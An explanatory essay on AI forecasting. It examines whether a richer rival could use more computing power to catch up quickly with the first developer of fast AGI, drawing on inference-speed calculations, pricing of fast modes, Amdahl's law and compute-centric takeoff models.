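# Whether rivals with more computing power could quickly catch up with the first fast AGI

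## The argument that more money closes the gap

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people can. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other companies are trying to build one. Researchers have long asked what happens if one developer, the leader, gets there first. They have also asked how long its lead would be, meaning the time the other developers, the followers, would need to reach what the leader can already do.

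An old argument is that the first developer's lead would be short. Suppose the first AGI works about as fast as a person on the computers its developer could afford. A richer company or a government could run or train a similar system on far more hardware, so that it thinks much faster than people do and could close a gap of months in weeks. If this is right, being first is worth rather little, and the developer with the most money ends up ahead.

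This argument has taken several forms. A 2010 talk by Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg centered on a "hardware overhang", meaning far more hardware than the first working system needs, and Andy Jones's 2020 forecast applied a similar idea to the budgets of language models. More recently, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* applied the reasoning to countries. It notes that the chips in both the United States and China are divided among many companies and uses, while the strength of an AI project depends on that project's own compute (computing power). China has much less compute in total, but it could still catch up, or even lead, by pooling its compute better than the United States does.

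### Speed and compute

Definitions of AGI vary. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* reserves the term for AI that can replace people cost-effectively at more than 95% of economic activity. A system that did a lawyer's work for ten times a lawyer's fee would fail that test, even though it could do the work. A richer rival might hope to improve on a capable but very expensive first system, so a definition without the cost requirement suits the question of catching up better.

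A real-time AGI takes about as long over a task as a skilled person would, while a fast AGI works many times faster at the same quality. The leader's AGI may be fast from the beginning, although the argument usually assumes that it is real-time. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, describes a "powerful AI" that he expects to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A leader with such a system would already have much of the speed that, according to the argument, a follower could buy.

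A language model can think much faster than a person and still take as long to finish a task, because it needs more thinking to complete it. Models produce text in tokens, which are pieces of words. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, the research organization Epoch AI puts human thinking at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second. By that measure, a model that produces 80 tokens a second is ten times as fast as a person. But Epoch AI also notes that GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. To finish in an hour, it has to produce about 28 to 280 tokens a second.

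People measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), in chips, or in the money spent on chips. Because chips differ a great deal, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) converts them into H100-equivalents, where one unit has the processing performance of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses the same unit. Its median estimates are that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers it covers, about 615,000. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. This is part of why the argument is plausible, since a follower with money but no chips can try to do the same.

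Developers use compute to train models and to run them, which is called inference. Training a model takes a large amount of compute once, while inference takes compute each time the model is used. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute to run models and half for research and training.

Training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so a developer that has just finished training has a very large amount of hardware on which to run the model. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, uses estimates of both amounts to conclude that the compute used to create the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. Amodei writes of millions. The two figures are far apart, and both are guesses about a system that did not yet exist, but both imply that the first developer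 would start with the capacity to run many copies.

### What extra hardware can buy

Running more copies of an AI is different from running it faster. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about the talk with Shulman, Sandberg wrote that extra hardware might let an AI run faster, have greater intellectual power, or exist in more copies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar division in his book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, he distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which does what a person does but faster; a collective superintelligence, which is made of many smaller intellects; and a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot.

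The same chips can run many copies of a model slowly or fewer copies faster. Dean worked through this tradeoff for a very large model on 1,000 specialized chips that a leading company might have in 2027. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Making each copy 30 times faster therefore cuts the number of copies by a factor of 440, and total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. Copies on the same chip can share the work of loading the model from memory, and the fast setup loses most of that saving. Spreading a single copy over more chips can also raise its speed only so far, because the chips end up spending their time passing data to one another.

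More copies speed up a job that splits into independent parts. But research often does not split well, since people have to design an experiment, run it and see the result before they know what to try next. Sandberg said that 10,000 people working for one year likely cannot beat 1,000 people working on the same thing for ten years. A follower that buys many real-time copies may have the same disadvantage as the 10,000.

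A developer can also spend money on improving its AI's answers. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, Shulman pointed out that a developer can use some of its compute to train larger AIs as well as to run more instances of the one it has. Alternatively, it can let the same model use more compute on each question. However, GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* explains that if a model's performance relies on extra compute when it is used, each copy costs more to run, the developer can run fewer copies at once, and the first human-level systems become more expensive.

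### The five premises

Put as premises, the argument looks like this.

1. More hardware makes a working system faster or better.
2. The developer of the first working system spent less on it than others could spend.
3. Others can learn how to build it.
4. A follower can turn money into compute quickly.
5. The leader does not pull away in the meantime.

If all five premises hold, a richer follower will soon have a faster or better AGI than the leader. The following sections test the premises one at a time against theory and against what AI developers have spent and copied.

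If extra hardware let a developer run only more copies of an AGI, not faster ones, a rich follower would get a large staff of real-time AGIs, which might be very valuable to it. It could still overtake a leader with a smaller staff on work that splits up easily, but it would stay about as far behind on work that has to be done step by step, however much it spent.

The second premise is about spending headroom, the ratio between what a developer could spend on a project and what it has spent. If the first AGI took nearly all the chips and money that anyone could bring together, no one can outspend its builder. Sandberg thought people who see hardware as the bottleneck would naturally expect this, because on their view someone builds human-level AI as soon as the biggest affordable computer is powerful enough. Followers would then have to wait for cheaper chips or more efficient software. GovAI's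 point about the cost of better answers supports the same conclusion, since a first system that is expensive to run leaves less room for rivals to spend more.

Without the recipe, a rival could buy many chips but would have no AGI to run on them. Shulman said in the 2023 interview that people can copy software freely, whereas for hardware it matters how much they spend. The argument therefore assumes that the recipe will spread easily and that spending on hardware will then decide who leads. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to expect the recipe to spread. Catching up to the frontier is easier than pushing it forward, partly because a follower can make use of its competitors' models. A very well-resourced follower might also steal the leader's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Stolen weights would help only a follower with the skill to use the model and improve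 it, and a follower that learned of the leader's success only from the news would have neither the weights nor the recipe.

The time needed to turn money into computing power is easy to overlook. A government that decides to spend a hundred billion dollars on AI still has to buy or rent chips, then house and power them, and the leader keeps working in the meantime. AI Futures Project's version of the argument avoids some of this delay, since the Chinese project in its scenario gathers chips that are already in the country.

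Shulman and Armstrong (2011), in an outline of a paper on AI arms races, imagined a state that has sole access to advanced AI for a few months or years and uses it to speed up its research. Rivals who are only months behind might then be many technological generations behind. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, described a leading project that pulls ahead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everything that others publish. But according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), if performance has a ceiling, the leaders reach it first and gain little from further improvements, while smaller developers narrow the gap.

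The premises about headroom and about the leader are in tension. Headroom exists when there is much more hardware in the world than the first AGI uses, but the leader can try to acquire that hardware too. It already knows how to build a working system, and its success gives investors a very strong reason to lend it money. For the argument to work, something has to keep the leader from scaling up while its followers do: caution, a regulator, a shortage of credit, or rivals who already hold the chips and will not rent them out. People who make the argument seldom say which of these they have in mind.

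### A worked example

How much each premise matters is easier to see with numbers. The ones below are an illustration and do not come from any forecast.

Work can be measured in months, where one month of work is what a real-time AGI project gets done in a month. When the follower decides to compete, the leader has done L months of work and continues at speed m. The leader stays at real time if m = 1 and has scaled up fivefold if m = 5. The follower needs d months to get its hardware, makes no progress during that time, and then starts at speed k with a known recipe.

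By the time the hardware is ready, the leader has added m·d months of work, so the gap has grown to L + m·d. From then on it shrinks by k − m every month. The follower draws level after

T = d + (L + m·d)/(k − m) months,

provided that k is larger than m. If it is not, the follower never draws level at all.

Take L = 6, so that the leader starts with half a year of work in hand.

| Leader's speed (m) | Follower's speed (k) | No delay | 3 months' delay | 12 months' delay |
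|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 days | 4 months | 14 months |
| 1 | 20 | 10 days | 3.5 months | 13 months |
| 5 | 10 | 5 weeks | 7 months | 25 months |
| 5 | 20 | 12 days | 4.4 months | 16 months |

The old argument applies to the case in the top left corner of the table, where the follower starts at once and runs at ten times the speed of a leader that stays at real time. That follower makes up half a year's work in 20 days. If it must wait a year for its hardware, it needs 14 months. Doubling its speed then saves only about one month, and no budget can bring the total below 12 months, because the follower spends that long waiting. If the leader has meanwhile scaled up to five times real time, the 14 months become 25.

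So the time a follower needs to catch up depends mostly on delay and the leader's own scaling, and the follower's budget matters less than the argument suggests. The budget still matters, though. Against a leader that runs at 5, a follower that goes from 10 to 20 catches up nine months sooner, because the gap closes at the difference between the two speeds, which triples from 5 to 15. But a leader with money of its own can shrink that difference by speeding up too.

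The leader's initial six months of work make little difference, accounting for only 20 days in the 14-month case. Each month of delay postpones the catch-up by k/(k − m) months, where k is the follower's speed and m is the leader's. That is 1.1 months if the leader works at real time and 2 months if it works at five times real time.

The example also shows that a lead can be measured in more than one way. After a year's delay, a follower at speed 10 needs about 18 more days to reach the point where the leader was on day zero, so by that measure the lead is about 12.6 months whatever the leader does. Catching up with a leader that keeps moving takes 14 or 25 months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a leader and a follower in AI, distinguishes three such measures: the gap in capability; the calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now;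 and the catch-up time, which is how many months the leader could halt and still stay ahead.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that his 2019 argument had confused two of these meanings, a lead measured in secret ideas and a lead measured in time. He illustrated the difference with two identical cars that speed up one after the other on a highway ramp. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead. If most of the push comes from a wind that blows on both cars equally, the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically.

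Suppose the leader in the example works at real time during the year of the follower's delay, and both then jump to speed 10 on the same day. The leader remains 18 months of work ahead from then on. At the new speed, 18 months of work takes only 1.8 months, so the follower is less than two months behind by the calendar, even though the lead in work has not shrunk.

The formula makes two simplifying assumptions, and both affect the result. It treats progress as proportional to speed, so that a system that thinks ten times as fast gets ten times as much done. It also takes speed as given, ignoring how much compute the follower had to buy to reach it. Gan assumes much weaker returns, with four times the research compute only doubling the pace of progress at a given level of capability. On that assumption, a follower with ten times the leader's compute would progress about 3.2 times as fast as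 the leader, and would need a hundred times the compute to progress ten times as fast. If the follower started a year late and the leader ran at real time, a follower with ten times the compute would catch up after 20 months instead of 14.

Gan's model includes a source of progress that the formula leaves out. Besides doing its own research, the follower picks up a share of the leader's advances each month, which helps less as the gap closes. In the model's main case, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader. Because that help fades, the follower would take 12 months to catch up even if the leader stopped completely. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months from the same starting point. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a published scenario and fitted the rest to them, so these figures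 illustrate the mechanism and do not measure any real pair of rivals. Whatever the figures, a follower cannot pass a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, because once the two are level there is nothing left to copy. The formula has the same condition, that k be larger than m.

The other large assumption is that the follower knows the recipe. If it has its chips after a year but still has to work out what to run on them, each further month of searching pushes back the date it catches up by 1.1 or 2 months, like any other month of delay. Theft would spare it the search, but how much else it gains depends on when the theft happens. A follower that stole everything on day zero, with its hardware a year away, would catch up only 20 days sooner than in the 14-month case. If it stole everything on the day the hardware arrived, it would catch up at once, after 12 months,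 even against the leader that had scaled up fivefold.

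## From human speed to faster than human: what extra hardware buys

The argument's first premise is that more hardware makes a working system faster or better. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) treats this as an open question: how much better does an AGI perform if someone runs roughly the same algorithms on more hardware? If doubling the hardware more than doubles performance, then once a human-level system costs as much as a human worker, a system that costs twice as much can already do more than two workers' work.

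AI Impacts also pointed out that whether extra hardware brings good returns depends on what you measure. If each doubling of hardware added 20 IQ points, the returns in IQ would be poor, because each further 20 points would require doubling the hardware again. But if being 20 points above the smartest human were enough to solve problems that thousands of scientists have failed to solve, the returns in discoveries would be enormous.

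AI Impacts had no data of its own. Some has since come from language models, and engineers can now calculate the limits on speed.

### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips run a forward pass, which is a calculation through every layer of the model. Each pass uses all the earlier tokens as input, so the model can't begin the hundredth token until it has the ninety-ninth. Extra chips therefore make one copy of the model faster only if they can shorten a single forward pass.

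A forward pass is mostly multiplying lists of numbers by the model's parameters, which are stored in the chip's memory. The chip has to read the parameters again for each new token, and reading them takes far longer than multiplying. *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (Steinhardt, 2022) works through a small example on an A100, an Nvidia chip one generation older than the H100. Reading the parameters takes 330 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 1.6, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

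Providers deal with this by batching many requests together. If the chip in Steinhardt's example handles 256 requests at once, it reads the parameters once for all of them, and the pass takes about 400 microseconds. Each user waits about a fifth longer, but the chip does 256 times as much work per pass, so each request costs much less to serve.

The time a chip takes to read its memory limits how fast it can run a model. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates that an H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 gigabytes. A model that fills the memory therefore can't produce more than about 41 tokens a second on one chip, unless each pass yields several tokens.

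To go faster, a developer splits the model across several chips, each of which reads only its own share of the parameters. But the chips have to combine their results before they can go on to the next step, and in a standard model they do this about four times per layer. A model with 80 layers needs 320 such exchanges for every token. Each exchange takes only microseconds, but it takes longer when more chips have to take part. In its simplest form, Erdil's model of this for n H100 chips is

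time per token = 8 microseconds × layers × (√n − 1) + model size / (n × memory bandwidth).

The first part is the delay between chips, which grows as n grows. The second is the time spent reading memory, which shrinks. For Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, the formula gives these results:

| Chips | Reading memory | Delay between chips | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
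| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |
| 400 | 0.1 ms | 12.2 ms | 82 |

The model runs fastest on 26 chips, and adding more slows it down. The formula overstates the slowdown at the bottom of the table, because engineers would connect 400 chips differently from 26. Even so, a given model on a given type of chip has a top speed that no amount of money can raise.

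Faster memory increases a model's speed by much less than it increases bandwidth. Erdil estimates that doubling memory bandwidth cuts the time per token by at most 20% when the text is short. Chips from the company Groq have about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an Nvidia H100, but served models only two to three times as fast as the best provider using Nvidia chips. Larger models are also slower. As a rule of thumb, a model with four times as many parameters runs at half the speed, so a follower that spends its money on training a larger model gives up some speed.

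Steinhardt was more optimistic about how much speed money could buy. In a 2022 post, he derived a rule that a developer willing to use hardware k times less efficiently can run a model k² times as fast. In *What will GPT 2030 look like* (2023), he applied the rule to a hypothetical language model of 2030. He guessed that it would run at about five times human speed by default, and at 125 times human speed for someone who paid five times as much per operation. If he is right, the first premise holds in a very strong form, because a follower with a moderately larger budget could run its AGI 25 times as fast as the leader's.

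The rule stops working when delays between chips account for most of the time, as Steinhardt noted. He estimated that a forward pass would take about 0.7 milliseconds for a model like DeepMind's Chinchilla. Erdil's estimate for Llama 3 70B, which has the same 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, is 4.3 milliseconds on newer chips. Erdil's estimates are the better guide to ordinary hardware because they fit the speeds that providers were achieving at the time.

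Better software has closed some of the gap. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Erdil finds that this can roughly double the speed at the same cost per token, without changing the large model's output.

Speed gets expensive well before it reaches its maximum, because fast service requires small batches. By Erdil's calculation, a provider can sensibly serve Llama 3.1 405B, a larger Meta model, at 61 tokens a second for $1.31 per million tokens, with 58 requests in the batch. The top speed is 122 tokens a second, with 48 chips serving one request. At Erdil's rental price of $2 an hour per chip, that is about $219 per million tokens, or 167 times the price for twice the speed. The comparison is extreme because a provider could add a few more users at almost the same speed, but Dean's trade-off between fast copies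 and many copies is similar.

### What developers charge for speed

AI companies now sell faster versions of their models for much less than these calculations would suggest. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that in early 2026 Anthropic charged six times its standard rate for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast. Output cost $150 per million tokens. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation lists the same speed-up on the newer Opus 5.5 at $40 and says that quality stays the same. Anthropic recommends fast mode for interactive work such as live debugging, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks.

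OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) introduced a service that runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed. The service uses Cerebras chips, each as large as a whole silicon wafer. According to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (2026), by Er, who writes for Cerebras, each chip has 44 gigabytes of memory built in, so the model's parameters don't have to be brought in from outside for every token. Er names memory as the main limit on ordinary chips, while Erdil stresses the delays between them. A wafer-sized chip should help with both, since it does the work of many separate chips.

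A follower wouldn't necessarily need such unusual hardware, though. OpenAI also offers an Ultrafast version of its larger GPT-6 Astra. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that this version runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips at up to eight times the standard speed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists a standard price of $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, lists the same model at $100 in Fast mode and $300 in Ultrafast. Ultrafast is up to eight times as fast as standard for six times the price, a much better deal than Anthropic's customers had at the beginning of the year. For the newer GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for Ultrafast until the end of February 2027, and six times after that.

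An introductory price is weak evidence of what the service costs to run. Fast capacity is also scarce. According to Sina Finance's *Cerebras首席执行官：公司难以满足OpenAI Ultrafast容量要求* (2026), Cerebras's chief executive said in November 2026 that demand for Ultrafast far exceeded capacity, which had led to limits on use. A follower that wanted top speed for an entire research staff might not be able to buy enough capacity.

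Still, these prices weaken the argument that rivals could catch up. If top speed costs about six times as much as standard speed, a leader that can afford to run its AGI at all can probably afford top speed for its most important work. A follower with a hundred times the leader's money could run a hundred times as many copies at top speed, but no single copy would run a hundred times as fast.

### Tokens and human speed

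Steinhardt's 2023 post takes its human speeds from published studies of reading, speech and thought, and assumes about 1.33 tokens per word. The table compares these speeds with GPT-5.6 Sol's top speed of 750 tokens a second and its standard speed, which OpenAI's figures imply is about 54 tokens a second.

| Human activity | Words a minute | Model at 54 tokens a second | Model at 750 tokens a second |
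|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 160 | 15 times as fast | 210 times |
| Reading | 300 | 8 times | 110 times |
| Thinking, in flashes of words | 380 | 6 times | 89 times |
| Thinking, expanded into full sentences | 4,200 | 0.6 times | 8 times |

The last two rows measure the same thoughts in different ways. People seem to think in fragments, and writing the fragments out in full makes them about ten times longer. So the two estimates of how fast people think differ by about a factor of ten, and by the higher one, a model at standard speed is slower than a person.

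There are other reasons to be wary of the comparison. Steinhardt points out that a model is writing as well as thinking, and sometimes it writes code that a person would produce slowly. On the other hand, models are wordy, so each word conveys less. Speed also doesn't measure quality. The smallest model Steinhardt tested, with 70 million parameters, wrote 64 times as fast as GPT-4 but was far less capable.

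Time per task is a better measure. If a model used as many tokens as Epoch AI counted for GPT-5, a software task that takes a person an hour would take the model between half an hour and five hours at the standard 54 tokens a second, and between 2 and 22 minutes at 750 tokens a second in Ultrafast mode. The model might therefore be anywhere from a fifth as fast as a person to twice as fast at standard speed, and roughly 3 to 27 times as fast in Ultrafast mode. These estimates leave out the time the model spends waiting for other programs.

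Models also become faster by needing fewer steps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation based on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75. Astra also scored higher. A follower needs research, not just extra chips, to get this kind of speed.

### Whether there has to be a slow stage

The old argument assumes that AGI will be slow or run at human speed before anyone makes it fast. Measured in words per minute, models had reached human speed by April 2023, before anyone had an AGI. Steinhardt found then that GPT-4 wrote about 490 tokens a minute, compared with a human thinking speed of about 500. If the first AGI uses about as many tokens per task as current models do, its developer could have a fast AGI from the first day, as Amodei expects.

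The first AGI might instead need far more thinking than current models. Suppose it uses 10 million tokens, all in one sequence, on work that takes a person an hour. At 54 tokens a second, this would take about 51 hours. At 750, the fastest service available in 2026, it would take almost four hours, which is still slower than a person. A very large model would also be slow. By the square-root rule, a model with a hundred times as many parameters would run at a tenth of the speed. In both cases, ending the slow stage would take better algorithms or better chips rather than more money.

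The follower gains most if the leader can afford to run its AGI at standard speed but no faster. That could happen if each copy costs thousands of dollars an hour to run, or if the leader is a small company that can't raise money quickly. This situation is possible, but it doesn't support the general claim that a richer rival can always think faster.

Further speedups may also be possible. The essay *LLMs can be faster* lists ways to shorten a model's delays, such as compressing its reasoning or stopping a calculation early when the answer is easy. Another is to start several short lines of thought at once and keep the best, which uses extra hardware to run more copies and get an answer sooner.

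### More copies and longer thinking

A follower that has reached top speed can still spend money on more copies or on letting each copy think longer. Both improve the system, but with diminishing returns.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues let a language model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, try each of a set of real software problems many times. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, more than the 43% that the best system of the time solved in a single attempt. The attempts don't depend on each other, so a developer with enough chips can run all 250 at once and wait hardly any longer than for one.

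That is a big improvement, but solving 3.5 times as many problems took 250 times as much computing. The improvement also relied on automatic tests to pick out the correct attempts. On tasks without such tests, where the researchers chose answers by majority vote, further attempts soon stopped helping. A follower with a million copies of an AGI would have the same difficulty wherever checking an idea is as hard as coming up with it.

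In the 2025 paper *s1*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested longer thinking by adding the word "Wait" whenever their model was about to finish reasoning, so that it continued and often checked its work. Its score on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 50% to 57%. Unlike running extra copies, thinking longer takes more time, so any extra speed a follower uses to think longer can't also be used to finish sooner.

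An older case, AlphaGo, comes close to the experiment that AI Impacts wanted. In 2016 DeepMind published the Go-playing program's ratings on different amounts of hardware, with the same thinking time per move. AlphaGo was rated 2,181 on one graphics chip, 2,890 on eight, about level with the European champion Fan Hui (2,908), and 3,168 on 280.

The first increase in chips, eightfold, added 709 points to the program's rating, and the next, 35-fold, added only 278. Still, a 278-point lead wins about five games out of six, so extra hardware made a program that was as good as a strong professional clearly better. This supports the premise, at least in Go. It also shows why AI Impacts worried about the choice of measure, since a small gain in rating can decide nearly every game. Whether a small advantage matters as much in research is a much harder question, because Go has fixed rules and a player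 can search ahead without waiting for real-world results.

### What doesn't speed up

Thinking is only part of most work. Someone has to run the experiment, wait for the delivery or get an answer from a person, and a faster AGI doesn't shorten any of that by itself. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl described the effect for computers in 1967. If a share f of a job's time can't be sped up and the rest goes s times as fast, the whole job goes

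1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times as fast. However large s becomes, the result never exceeds 1/f.

Suppose a research project lasts 20 weeks, with five spent on experiments and 15 on thinking, programming and writing. An AGI that does the second part ten times as fast cuts the 15 weeks to a week and a half, so the whole project takes six and a half weeks, about a third of the original time. At a hundred times the speed, the project still takes a little over five weeks, and no AGI can get it below five because the experiments take that long.

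Cerebras's own tests show the effect. Er reports that Ultrafast finished tasks in GDPval, a set of realistic office tasks, 5.6 times as fast as the standard version, although it can produce tokens up to 14 times as fast. If it produced tokens 14 times as fast throughout, about 12% of the standard version's time went on something other than producing tokens, and even producing tokens instantly would make the tasks less than nine times as fast. The tasks were done entirely on a computer and involved no laboratory work or waiting for other people.

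The effect is worse for a follower racing a leader that is also fast. The table is based on the worked example from the first section, in which the leader starts six months of work ahead, and on the assumption that experiments take up a quarter of the time at human speed.

| Leader's thinking speed | Follower's thinking speed | Follower's delay | Catch-up time, no experiments | Catch-up time, a quarter experiments |
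|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | none | 20 days | 3 months |
| 1 | 10 | 12 months | 14 months | 21 months |
| 5 | 10 | none | 5 weeks | 10 months |
| 5 | 10 | 12 months | 25 months | 74 months |

In the bottom row, the follower still thinks twice as fast as the leader, but it gets work done only 3.1 times as fast as a real-time project, compared with 2.5 times for the leader. Most of the follower's extra hardware just lets it finish thinking sooner and then wait for the same experiments. Even with infinite thinking speed, it would need three years to catch up.

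The fixed share can sometimes shrink, though. Many experiments run on computers, and a follower with more chips can run more of them at once and sometimes finish each one sooner. A clever system might also choose better experiments and need fewer. OpenAI reports that its researchers commonly run a batch of experiments overnight and check the results in the morning, and that with Ultrafast this cycle is becoming short enough to repeat several times in a working day.

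The share of time that faster thinking can't shorten also varies a great deal between fields. Steinhardt expected mathematics to speed up the most, because it requires only thinking and writing, and a proof can be checked without an experiment. If 1% of the time is fixed, an AGI that thinks a hundred times as fast finishes the work about 50 times as fast. In a field where half the time is spent waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover, the same AGI would finish almost twice as fast.

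## Whether the first working system will have used the largest available budget

The argument's second premise is that the leader spent much less on the first AGI than others could spend. How likely this is depends on what has been delaying AGI.

### Hardware or ideas

Several AI researchers had made similar forecasts that computers more powerful than the human brain would become cheap within a few decades and that human-level software would follow within another two, so human-level AI would arrive before 2060. In response, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) asked in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* how much spare hardware there would be when it arrived. Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer*, gives two answers.

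If hardware is the bottleneck, the first AGI needs something close to the largest machine that researchers can afford. Little extra hardware is then available to scale it up, and afterward it can improve only about as fast as hardware does.

If ideas are the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing insight. By the time they find it, computers are much more powerful than an AGI needs (a "hardware overhang"), and its developer can run many copies, or faster or larger versions, right away.

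The size of the overhang depends on how late the missing ideas arrive. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two and a half years, computing is 16 times cheaper after ten years and about 4,000 times cheaper after thirty. Sandberg concluded that an early AGI would probably improve gradually, while a late one could improve very suddenly. For the same reason, a richer follower has more room to outspend the leader if AGI comes late.

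Sandberg suspected that ideas were the bottleneck, because hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists 20-fold without an equally dramatic improvement in AI. That was reasonable in 2010, but researchers had not yet seen neural networks improve predictably with more compute.

There are also cases between these two. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the ratio between the compute that exists when the software is ready for AGI and the compute that AGI requires. With a ratio of 8, hardware never slows the path from AGI to superintelligence. With a ratio of 2, hardware runs short between AGI and superintelligence, and with a ratio of 0.75, a shortage delays AGI itself. These values are assumed, not estimated, but they show how little compute a follower might have to work with. At a ratio of 2, even a follower with all of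 the existing compute would have only twice what the first AGI needs.

### The case for a budget limit

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the compute and data used to train it. A developer that trusts the formula expects a larger training run to produce a better model, so it has good reason to spend as much as it can raise. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress."

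The growth in training runs fits this view. According to *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025), training the image-recognition model AlexNet in 2012 took roughly 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 took nearly 10<sup>26</sup>, almost a hundred million times as much.

MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* is a thought experiment about training a current model on the hardware of 1946. The best machine of that year, ENIAC, did about 5,000 additions a second, so 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have taken it around 600 trillion years. Even someone who knew exactly how to build a language model could not have built one in 1946. This is good evidence that language models were not possible until hardware improved, though a different kind of algorithm might need much less computing power.

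Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of takeoff, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, works out what this view implies. Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the methods of 2020, and that better algorithms only reduce the amount. He therefore measures progress in effective compute:

effective compute in the largest training run = quality of software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

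His best guess is that AGI requires 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that an AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks requires 10<sup>32</sup>. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

One way for developers to cover that distance is to put a larger share of the world's AI chips into a single run. Davidson estimated that, when he wrote, they could raise this share by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and he expected the remaining room to shrink to a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030. In his model, investors "wake up" when AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, and the share then roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. A few years later, the largest run uses about 10% of the world's AI compute. A rival that got all the rest would then have only about nine times as much compute as the leader.

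The best argument against the second premise is that weaker AI systems will earn a lot of money before AGI arrives, so investors will pay for large machines without waiting for it. By the time AGI arrives, they will have used up most of the headroom for larger machines. The trend so far is consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, although that covers all their work, not just their largest training runs.

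Davidson's model also allows for the opposite case, in which AGI is easier than expected and developers reach it while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips. They can then scale up very quickly. But we can't use the model to estimate the chance of a new kind of AI that needs little computing power, because it assumes that AGI will come from improving and scaling current methods.

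### The case for a cheap prototype

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, rejects that assumption. He thinks large language models will never become AGI and that a different kind of algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain, eventually will. His main evidence is that the instructions for building the brain fit in a fairly small genome, and that people with the same brain design invented farming, science and computers. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet.

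Byrnes guesses that a human-level, human-speed AGI of this kind would need about one gaming graphics chip, both to run and to train from scratch. That is a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train language models in 2022. If he is right, far more compute will be available than such an AGI needs. He expects that the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of these AGIs, and that tens of thousands of people and organizations could train one once the method is known.

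Nobody has found such an algorithm yet, but that doesn't prove that none exists or that it would have to be complicated. Byrnes admits that very profitable technologies seldom go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but he thinks some do. One of his comparisons is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem that had a million-dollar prize and was still unsolved when he wrote.

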